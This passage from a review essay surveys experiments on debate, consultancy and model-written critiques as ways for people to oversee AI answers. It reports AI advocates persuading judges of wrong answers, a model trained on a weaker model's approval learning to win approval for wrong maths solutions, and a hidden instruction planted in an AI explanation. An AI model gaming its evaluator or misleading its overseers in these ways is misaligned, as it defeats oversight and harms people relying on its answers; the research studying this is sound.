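Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Khan and colleagues used only AI advocates, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Their final test collected 953 judgments from 21 judges on 47 questions.

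| Advocates | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with two |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people | 74% (96 judgments) | 84% (154 judgments) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 | 80% (76 judgments) | 78% (87 judgments) |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |

In Khan's study, judges who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript. The gap in judges' accuracy between one human advocate and two, measured by Michael and his colleagues, is less certain than the gap in Khan's study. They introduced consultancy, the one-advocate condition, only partway through data collection, when the mix of participants had changed, and the difference is only just significant (p = 0.04).

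The GPT-4 row is an exception because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human advocates persuaded judges of a wrong answer 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. It often revealed that its answer was wrong, for example by supplying good arguments for the other side. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended a wrong one, perhaps because they kept suspecting a lie they hadn't found.

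Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Michael and his colleagues found that the average gap between how sure judges were and how often they were right was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. In consultancies, the average judge scored −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped. They were right 74% of the time, but the penalties for confident mistakes and extra rounds outweighed that. In Khan's debates without questioning, judges were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those were right.

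### What misled the judges

Both groups of researchers labelled the causes of the wrong judgments. A judgment could have more than one cause, and the table gives the share of wrong judgments with each cause.

| Cause | Michael: one advocate | Michael: two | Khan: one advocate | Khan: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of the advocate for the wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
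| Advocate for the right answer used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Advocate for the right answer didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge missed an argument or a piece of evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |

Michael's percentages come from only about 25 wrong judgments in each format, so 52% is 13 cases. Khan's come from 161. Even so, in both studies a lone advocate misled judges mostly by leaving something out, as in the fingerprint paragraph. In Khan's consultancies, only 14% of the mistakes involved a judge siding with the advocate without plausible evidence.

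An opponent can supply what a lone advocate leaves out, so judges' mistakes in debates mostly had a different cause. Often, the advocate for the right answer didn't use a quotation from the story that would have settled the question. Michael and his colleagues see this as encouraging because a more skilled advocate would miss fewer such quotations, but they acknowledge that greater skill would also help the advocate for the wrong answer.

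### How much of the gain comes from hearing both sides

Debate gives the judge two things that a consultancy lacks, a case for the other answer and a rebuttal of each case. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of what the second case is worth by itself. A judge who hears one advocate has to decide whether the argument is good enough to accept. A judge who hears two only has to decide which argument is better, so a general readiness to believe advocates no longer matters. If the two arguments make independent impressions, the expected accuracy is

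accuracy with both cases = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, the reverse of the function z. The √2 is there because the judge compares two impressions, each with its own random error.

Michael's judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that a lone human advocate defended. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 88% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.43. The formula then predicts 84% accuracy from hearing both cases, which matches the debates. For Khan's judges, it predicts at least 86%, and they reached 88%. For Michael's GPT-4 advocates, it predicts 89%, but the debates reached only 78%. GPT-4's poor lies may have been easier to expose when a judge could question GPT-4 alone and at length.

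*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested the same idea directly, with a language model as the judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with one advocate. When it judged separate cases for the two answers and the researchers combined its verdicts, accuracy rose to 72%. When it read both cases together, accuracy was 75%, as the formula predicts, although neither advocate had seen the other's argument. A full debate with rebuttals raised accuracy to 77%. The judge was as accurate after single-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-round debates.

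Most of the advantage of two opposing advocates over one therefore seems to come from simply hearing both sides. This fits Brenner's experiments with legal disputes, in which people who read one side failed to allow for the other. Rebuttal could still be useful, since these advocates were often poor at it, as the error table shows. A small trained model may be even worse at it.

### Advocates optimised to persuade

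Training on human approval may make models more persuasive, so it matters how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. Khan and his colleagues varied how persuasive the advocates were by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from. They ranked the debaters in a tournament judged by a language model. Judges became more accurate as opposing debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advocates became more persuasive.

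The fall is partly arithmetic. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan's model judge sided with the strongest lone advocates more than 90% of the time. Since those advocates were right only half the time, a judge who agrees with 90% of them must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers and can't be right more than 60% of the time. A debate judge always has to reject one of the two advocates, so extra persuasiveness changes accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

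In Khan's tournament, the same model won more often when it defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with the model's overall strength. Results from human judges offer some support as well. They were less accurate in another 519 judgments, where the debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which the tournament had ranked lower, than they had been with GPT-4 models. But those judgments used different questions, and weaker models differ in more than persuasiveness.

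Arnesen and his colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade the judge. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone advocate had no clear effect on it. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained lone advocate seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' success with the trained judge carried over to a different judge model, but the lone advocate's carried over much less well, probably because it had learned what worked on one particular judge.

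A larger test had similar results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was about two points higher. But this worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

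### Debates with no hidden text

Hiding the story from the judges makes for a tidy experiment, but it leaves them ignorant in an unusual way. Carro and colleagues instead used questions about science and technology, such as whether a European fusion reactor had set an energy record or had never managed a fusion reaction. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates. Human judges chose an answer, then either read a debate or questioned a single advocate, and then chose again.

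Carro and her colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. They conclude that debate improves people's judgments and consultancy doesn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. Carro's result is weaker than the rise of 16 points suggests, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Many of its members were presumably guessing, and if they had guessed again, they would have moved back towards 50%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final gap of 8.8 points between them is only about 1.2 standard errors.

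Other participants read a debate before discussing it in a group, and including them gives a better estimate of the effect's size. After reading, they and the debate group were right 61.3% of the time overall, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Debate therefore probably helps people on questions like these, but far less than the 88% in Khan's study suggests.

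### Rhetoric that favours one side

Debate should help only if judges respond to the substance of what they read. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 68 debates, written by language models, about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither side was allowed to invent facts. In 64 of the debates, the researchers changed the rhetoric on one side, sometimes the right side and sometimes the wrong one. The changes were of four types: anchoring, fallacies, jargon and verbosity. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

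The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual types of change ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was significant alone, and there was no sign that the effect differed between types.

However, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect the same techniques would have without this selection. But a model trained to win a judge's approval would go through a similar selection, so the figure may be a fair guide to what such training could produce. All the debates came from four stories, and the interval doesn't account for how the effect might vary between stories.

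Speaking order may have mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, with two stories for each order, and the culprits may have been easier to identify in the two where that side spoke first. Average accuracy was about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

About 30% of the judges could later identify the side with the altered rhetoric. These judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and her colleagues suggest that noticing the rhetoric led judges to discount it. But the researchers asked only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

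### Whether the truth is easier to defend

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. The case for it rests on their premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Khan's tournament is the clearest support for this, since the same model argued better for the right answer than for a wrong one, and this advantage grew as the model became more skilled. The experiments also suggest that the advantage depends heavily on the conditions.

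The most important condition seems to be evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and his colleagues used a language model to judge debates that contained only verified quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, so the arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong. When asked, 81% of the human judges who answered said they relied mainly on the quotations. This agrees with Parrish's finding that arguments added nothing to quotations. Khan and his colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, an advocate could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

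It also matters whether the evidence settles the question. In 26% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to show with quotations. Liu's detective stories were probably difficult for the same reason. Both sides had the same facts, which could support more than one interpretation, and the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty as the rival. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive. Attending to physical evidence may help, or some stories may just have had more of it.

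For debate to help, the opponent has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate improved judgments only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent who had heard of adermatoglyphia could refute the fingerprint paragraph in one sentence, and the judge could look the disorder up. But a second copy of the model that wrote the paragraph might make the same mistake. Apart from Kenton's maths problems, the debates here avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the right answer and assign someone to defend it. When a model makes a mistake of its own, there may be nobody in the debate who knows the right answer.

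## Adding a critique or an opposing case to the explanation

A debate gives the evaluator a lot of text to read for one answer. A developer could instead add reasons for doubt to the answer the evaluator already sees. For the fingerprint paragraph, this could be a critique that lists flaws, such as the lack of evidence that fingerprints develop the same way in everyone. It could also be an argument that the answer is no, because people with adermatoglyphia have smooth fingertips, or a two-sided explanation that gives the cases for both yes and no.

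All of these can lead people to reject more wrong answers, but they can also lead people to reject more right ones.

### A critique that only makes people warier

Suppose evaluators who read an AI's explanations accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A developer then adds a critique to every answer, and both rates fall by 15 percentage points.

| | Explanation only | Explanation and critique |
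|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.55 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 72% | 63% |

With this critique, people accept a quarter fewer wrong answers but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so measuring only overreliance would make the critique look like a success. If acceptance of right and wrong answers falls by the same x points, accuracy changes by (1 − 2p) × x, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. The critique therefore lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the critique is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

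An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't detect this problem from accuracy, because the gains and losses cancel out.

### Critiques written by models

OpenAI ran the two best-known experiments on model-written critiques. Both used models much weaker than today's, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Workers who also saw up to eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

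To check whether the extra flaws were real, the researchers included summaries that other workers had written to mislead, each with a deliberately hidden flaw. Workers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when workers had help and 73% when they didn't. The share of false criticisms therefore barely changed, but workers with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that false ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

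Help from the model also lowered workers' average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of seven. That drop doesn't show whether workers marked down good summaries as well as bad ones.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faulty programs. It caught more of the bugs that contractors had planted than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But a person had already spotted these mistakes, so they don't include the errors that people miss, which matter most here.

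CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly noted that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but it also made the trivial objection that the program opened files only for reading. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors without it.

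McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, a second rater found a problem that serious in only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the gap probably reflects real errors that the first rater missed. But the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some of the people who read its critiques may have believed a false criticism.

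One of their experiments tested whether critiques help people tell working solutions from broken ones. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. Being more wary in general couldn't help them, because they had to choose one of the two. The critiques made no significant difference. The model had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, and the researchers suspect that a critic with a single attempt couldn't find the bugs in the failed ones. They expected more capable critics to do better, which is plausible, but the experiment shows that a critic can find many flaws in ordinary work without helping people choose correctly on hard problems.

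### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* measures how plausible people find an answer after reading a case for it, a case against it, or both. GPT-4o argued for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages the results across the two sets of 50 questions.

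| What people read with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

People separated right answers from wrong ones best when they read no arguments. An argument against an answer lowered the rating of right answers by about 1.2 points and of wrong answers by about 0.5. Wrong answers started closer to the bottom of the scale, so their ratings had less room to fall. As a share of that room, the drops were similar, at 38% for right answers and 34% for wrong ones, so GPT-4o's objections worked about as well on both. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o objected that many people share their bedrooms.

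Arguments for a right answer lowered its rating too. The researchers suggest that readers who see an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" may conclude that it is only plausible. Reading both arguments gave a result between the two. Right answers lost about 0.7 points, and wrong ones hardly changed.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different people, so some of the difference could come from who took part. People could also answer these questions by themselves, which left room for the arguments to make their judgments worse. Where people knew less, as with the fact-checking claims and the exam problems, showing them both sides didn't reliably help them tell correct from incorrect answers either.

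### A second model that disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) took the opposing case from a second model. In their experiment, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model that was wrong on eight of them. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw highlights on the words that supported it, and a third saw both, then another model's opposite prediction with its own highlights. The third group accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than the second, and its accuracy wasn't significantly lower. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely become less willing to agree.

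The formula from the worked example shows why that argument is weak. The first model was right on 60% of these reviews, so a general loss of trust would lower accuracy by only a fifth of a point for every point of agreement lost. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.34 with one explanation. With the dissent, it was about the same as for people who had no AI, whose kappa was 0.115. If people and the model chose each label about half the time, agreement fell from about 67% to 56%. If that fall were spread evenly over right and wrong predictions, accuracy would drop by about two points. The standard error of a difference between two groups of this size is also about two points, so the experiment would probably not have detected the drop.

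People without any AI were right 61% of the time, and no form of help changed that significantly. The simplest explanation is that the second model's disagreement led people to discount the advice and judge the reviews for themselves. One participant wrote that they consulted the AI briefly and then decided alone. Discounting the advice protects people when the AI is no better than they are, as it was on these 20 reviews. But the first model was right on 87% of reviews in general, so ignoring it would usually be a mistake.

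A fourth group saw a single model's evidence for and against its own prediction. This group accepted more wrong predictions than the group that saw a second model disagree. An explicit opposite verdict may prompt more doubt than a few highlighted words that support the other answer.

Teams have long done something similar by appointing a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing opinion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role often argue weakly because they don't believe their own arguments. An AI system might do better. The paper cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which found that a language model playing devil's advocate could, under the right conditions, improve the decisions of groups predicting risks.

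### Explaining why the AI's answer beats another

A contrastive explanation can also name a different answer and argue against it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a 62-year-old retiree who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI told some participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that Pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. Others saw an ordinary explanation of why Pilates suited her. The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were right about 71% of the time.

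Among 628 participants, those who had seen contrastive explanations later answered 47% of questions correctly without AI, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after no AI. While they had the AI, however, they accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions, the same as people with ordinary explanations. Accuracy was also nearly the same (56% and 58%), so there is no sign that contrastive explanations much changed how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones or how readily they accepted suggestions.

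The researchers had thought that showing two options might reduce overreliance, as second opinions had in some earlier experiments. They suspect it didn't because of how they had built the errors. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, its alternative was even worse, so people compared two wrong answers and picked the better one. The same could easily happen with a real system, since a model that can't identify the right answer can't offer it as the alternative.

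People who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs accepted 59% of wrong suggestions. Answering first usually reduces overreliance, but here reading an argument against their own answer may have removed that benefit.

### Showing doubts only to people who trust the AI

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides the best evidence that raising doubts about an answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In its experiments, people answered multiple-choice science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 64% to 71% of the time. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI out of ten. GPT-4o wrote counter-explanations that gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it outright.

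One group saw counter-explanations only when their trust was above eight. At those times, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than with no counter-explanations, depending on the task, and the sum of overreliance and underreliance was 19% to 36% lower. Since the sum fell by 36% in one setting and overreliance never fell by more than 23%, underreliance must also have fallen in that setting. If people there had only become more reluctant to accept advice, underreliance would have risen, so they seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

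When people saw counter-explanations with every answer, the benefit was smaller. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw them than when they saw none. The researchers suggest that people pay less attention to counter-explanations that always appear.

The groups were small, with 30 people for each version of the science task and 20 doctors for each version of the diagnosis task. Reading doubts can also lower trust, so the people who still trusted the AI may have differed between groups. And GPT-4o probably knew more of the answers than the simulated AI did. If so, its reasons against wrong answers would have been better than its reasons against right ones, and people were in effect getting advice from a stronger model. That is useful where a stronger model exists, but it doesn't show that a model's doubts about its own answers would help as much.

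### Who checks the critique

A critique may also be plausible but wrong. An evaluator who can't judge the explanation may be no better at judging the critique, and a critique of the critique raises the same difficulty (the regress problem).

How much an objection should count depends on how often the critic objects to right answers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a critic objects to 90% of its wrong answers and 70% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic objects to 18 wrong ones and 56 right ones, so an answer with an objection has a 24% chance of being wrong, barely above the original 20%. If the critic objected to only 10% of right answers, the chance would be 69%. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to produce a criticism even when an answer was perfect, so the existence of a criticism was no evidence that the answer was wrong, and the reader had to judge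 the criticism's content.

Evaluators can recognize some bad critiques by their contradictions. *RealCritic* (2025) lists several kinds, such as a critique that calls a solution wrong after confirming every step in it, or one that calls a solution correct after pointing out an error. Evaluators can't detect a false but consistent critique this way.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and they tested whether the task keeps getting easier with each further level of critique. They had 32 graduates answer five sets of 64 questions from Chinese exams, with one set in maths. At the first level, participants read two attempted solutions and gave their own answer. At the second they also read two critiques, and at the third they read critiques of those critiques. The table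 gives the share of maths questions they got right when other people wrote the earlier texts and, on harder questions, when Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, wrote them.

| What people did | Earlier texts by people | Earlier texts by the model | Model's own accuracy in the texts just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 66.3% | 43.8% | – |
| Judged solutions | 82.5% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Judged critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
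| Judged critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level. Part of the gain came from seeing more attempts, since a majority vote among seven separate answers got 85.9%, but the chain of critiques did better. When people judged the model's work, accuracy rose at first and then fell at the third level, where they were only one question better than the critiques they were reading. With a smaller model, accuracy on the maths and English tests also fell at that level, by one or two questions. Falls this small could be due to chance, but the results give little reason to think that adding levels keeps helping when a model writes the texts.

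A shared critique can also lead several evaluators to the same mistake. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, and the narrower range might reflect better judgment. But if the critique had missed something important, the four similar ratings would have looked like independent agreement.

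The regress ends when a criticism contains a claim that the evaluator can check. A programmer can create a folder called "/safedir2" and see whether the faulty program opens a file in it, and anyone can look up adermatoglyphia. There is no similar check for whether a bedroom counts as private. In the experiment where CriticGPT's comments didn't help contractors choose between two programs, the contractors weren't allowed to run the code.

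## Explanations that agree with what the evaluator already believes

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations are most dangerous when they match what evaluators already believe. Evaluators who already agree with an answer have less reason than those who doubt it to read a critique or check the explanation themselves. But an AI's agreement can also be a good reason to feel more confident, which partly explains the mixed evidence.

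### When agreement is good evidence

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having flu and a 20% chance of having each of two other illnesses. An AI that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other options, then says flu. By Bayes' rule, which Khanna and colleagues applied to their medical students, the doctor should now be 92% sure it is flu. If the AI had named one of the other illnesses, the doctor should have switched to it and been 67% sure. Evaluators should treat explanations similarly, giving more weight to a reason that fits well-founded knowledge than to one that clashes with it.

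Weaker scrutiny means checking an explanation less carefully because the evaluator agrees with its conclusion. Some of that is sensible too, because agreement makes an error less likely and checking less worthwhile. But the doctor's 92% is calculated on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's own. If the two always made the same mistakes, the AI's agreement would be no evidence, and the doctor should stay at 60%. False confirmation happens when the AI shares a person's mistake and so makes the person surer of it. ChatGPT's paragraph on fingerprints could falsely confirm the belief of anyone who already assumed that everybody is born with them.

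### Reading less when the AI agrees

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and answered again. Their second answer took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed.

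In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who saw the case missed the instruction. This was the easiest case in the set, and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. The researchers didn't hide an instruction in an explanation that contradicted people's first answers, so it's unclear how much of the inattention came from agreement.

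When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.36. The odds of switching were 6.5 times higher with a written explanation than with none, and 4.9 times higher with a bar chart of the same information. For someone with a one-in-three chance of switching, odds 6.5 times higher would mean a chance of about three in four.

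The estimates are very rough, with an interval from 2 to 22 for the written explanations. The researchers tested the written explanations and bar charts in a later round, with a different AI of the same accuracy, so some of the difference may come from the AI's suggestions. People with no AI experience seemed the easiest to sway. With a written explanation, they switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. People with experience switched in 51% and 37% of those cases, respectively.

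In Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues' *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 lay people chose among three diagnoses for fictional patients, then heard a recommendation with a short reason. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09. They took 2.7 seconds on average to decide after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

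The lopsided change in confidence, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, could also result from sound updating. They reason that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after agreement, but this doesn't hold for the doctor in the example. Agreement takes the doctor from 60% to 92% sure of flu, and contradiction takes the doctor from 60% sure of flu to 67% sure of something else, so confidence rises either way. The participants' answers show a similar pattern, in that those who switched diagnosis became slightly more confident (+0.24) and those who kept theirs became less confident (−0.36). Ruling out sound updating would require knowing how reliable participants thought the AI was.

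### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested the effect of agreement with judges' existing beliefs on questions with known answers. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, then spent three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o advocate, who defended the right answer about half the time. They could ask questions before answering again. There were 448 sessions of each type.

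The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after. The last two columns split the sessions with one advocate by whether the advocate argued for the judge's first answer.

| Judges | Debate | One advocate | Advocate agreed with judge | Advocate disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 60.0 → 61.3 | 62.8 → 58.7 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 | 61.3 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 52.6 |
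| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 58.8 → 63.2 | 59.8 → 65.4 |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Mainstream judges did worse after hearing one advocate and sceptical judges did somewhat better, but the difference in how the two groups responded to the two formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A judge's general outlook also did little to predict whether they would be right on a particular claim. Someone who believes that masks work can still be wrong about cloth masks, for example, and both groups started at around 60% accuracy.

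The largest fall in the table, from 65.5% to 52.6%, happened when the advocate disagreed with mainstream judges. If agreement were the main danger, the largest fall should have happened when the advocate agreed with them. Judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the advocate disagreed, although the researchers write that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". Judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the advocate argued against it, and the figure for mainstream judges was 61%.

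Even so, the before-and-after figures understate the harm of agreement, because a judge who starts with a wrong answer can't become less accurate when an advocate supports it. The judge does lose a chance to be corrected. Judges kept 81% of the wrong answers that an advocate supported. Among mainstream judges who started out wrong, only 9% reached the right answer after hearing an advocate who agreed with them, compared with about 43% after a debate.

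Disagreement did so much harm in this experiment partly because the advocates were, by design, right only half the time. The judges were right more often, so an advocate who disagreed with the judge was right only 37% of the time. A real system is usually right more often than its users.

Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and people alone are right 63% of the time whether or not the AI is. About 13 of its 20 wrong answers would contradict someone who was right, and 7 would match someone's mistake. If people accepted these at the rates in this experiment (51% and 81%), they would accept about 6 of each. But people alone tend to do worse on the questions that models get wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, they were right on only 49% of these. If people were right that often here, they would accept about 8 wrong answers that matched their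 own and 5 that contradicted them. False confirmation could therefore account for most of the errors that people accept from an accurate AI, although people would have made many of those errors on their own. This calculation assumes that people would respond to an accurate AI as they did to these advocates, but they might well trust it more.

Judges who heard one advocate were also badly overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debates. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. The experiment had no group that saw only the AI's verdict, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed to these results.

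### Experts who share the AI's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) studied false confirmation among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Overestimating this can make a genetic test miss a mutation. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again from the same images, this time with an AI's estimate shown. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors.

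The researchers looked at cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points, and calculated how strongly the final estimate followed the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of a flawed first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's figure and 0.25 for the first estimate. So if the AI's figure was ten points higher, the final estimate was about six points higher. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was 3.87 out of five in the first situation and 3.24 in the second.

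These results suggest that experts listen more to an AI that shares their mistake, but the way the researchers chose the cases weakens this evidence. The group with similar estimates included only cases where the final estimate was still wrong in the same direction. This excluded cases where an expert saw the AI's similar figure and then corrected the mistake, so the data can't show how often agreement prevents a correction. A simpler measure of how far experts moved toward the AI's figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), differed much less (0.55 against 0.49). Confidence may have been higher because the images on which people and the AI agree are easier to read. The AI's estimate also always came with an explanation, which showed a typical tumour cell and a typical normal cell from the image, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the estimate.

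An earlier field experiment, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović's *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), did have a comparison group without explanations. In six job centres in a European country, counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of how likely each newly unemployed person was to stay out of work for a year or more. In three of the centres, they also saw the six factors that contributed most to the estimate. Counsellors became relatively more confident in their final assessment when these factors included ones that they seemed, from their own decisions, to regard as strong causes.

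But the factors showed only what had influenced the algorithm's output. If the list included being over 56, for example, a counsellor could easily read it as confirmation that age keeps people out of work. Still, confidence can rise without decisions getting worse, and differences between the six centres could explain some of the effect.

### How training can teach a model to agree

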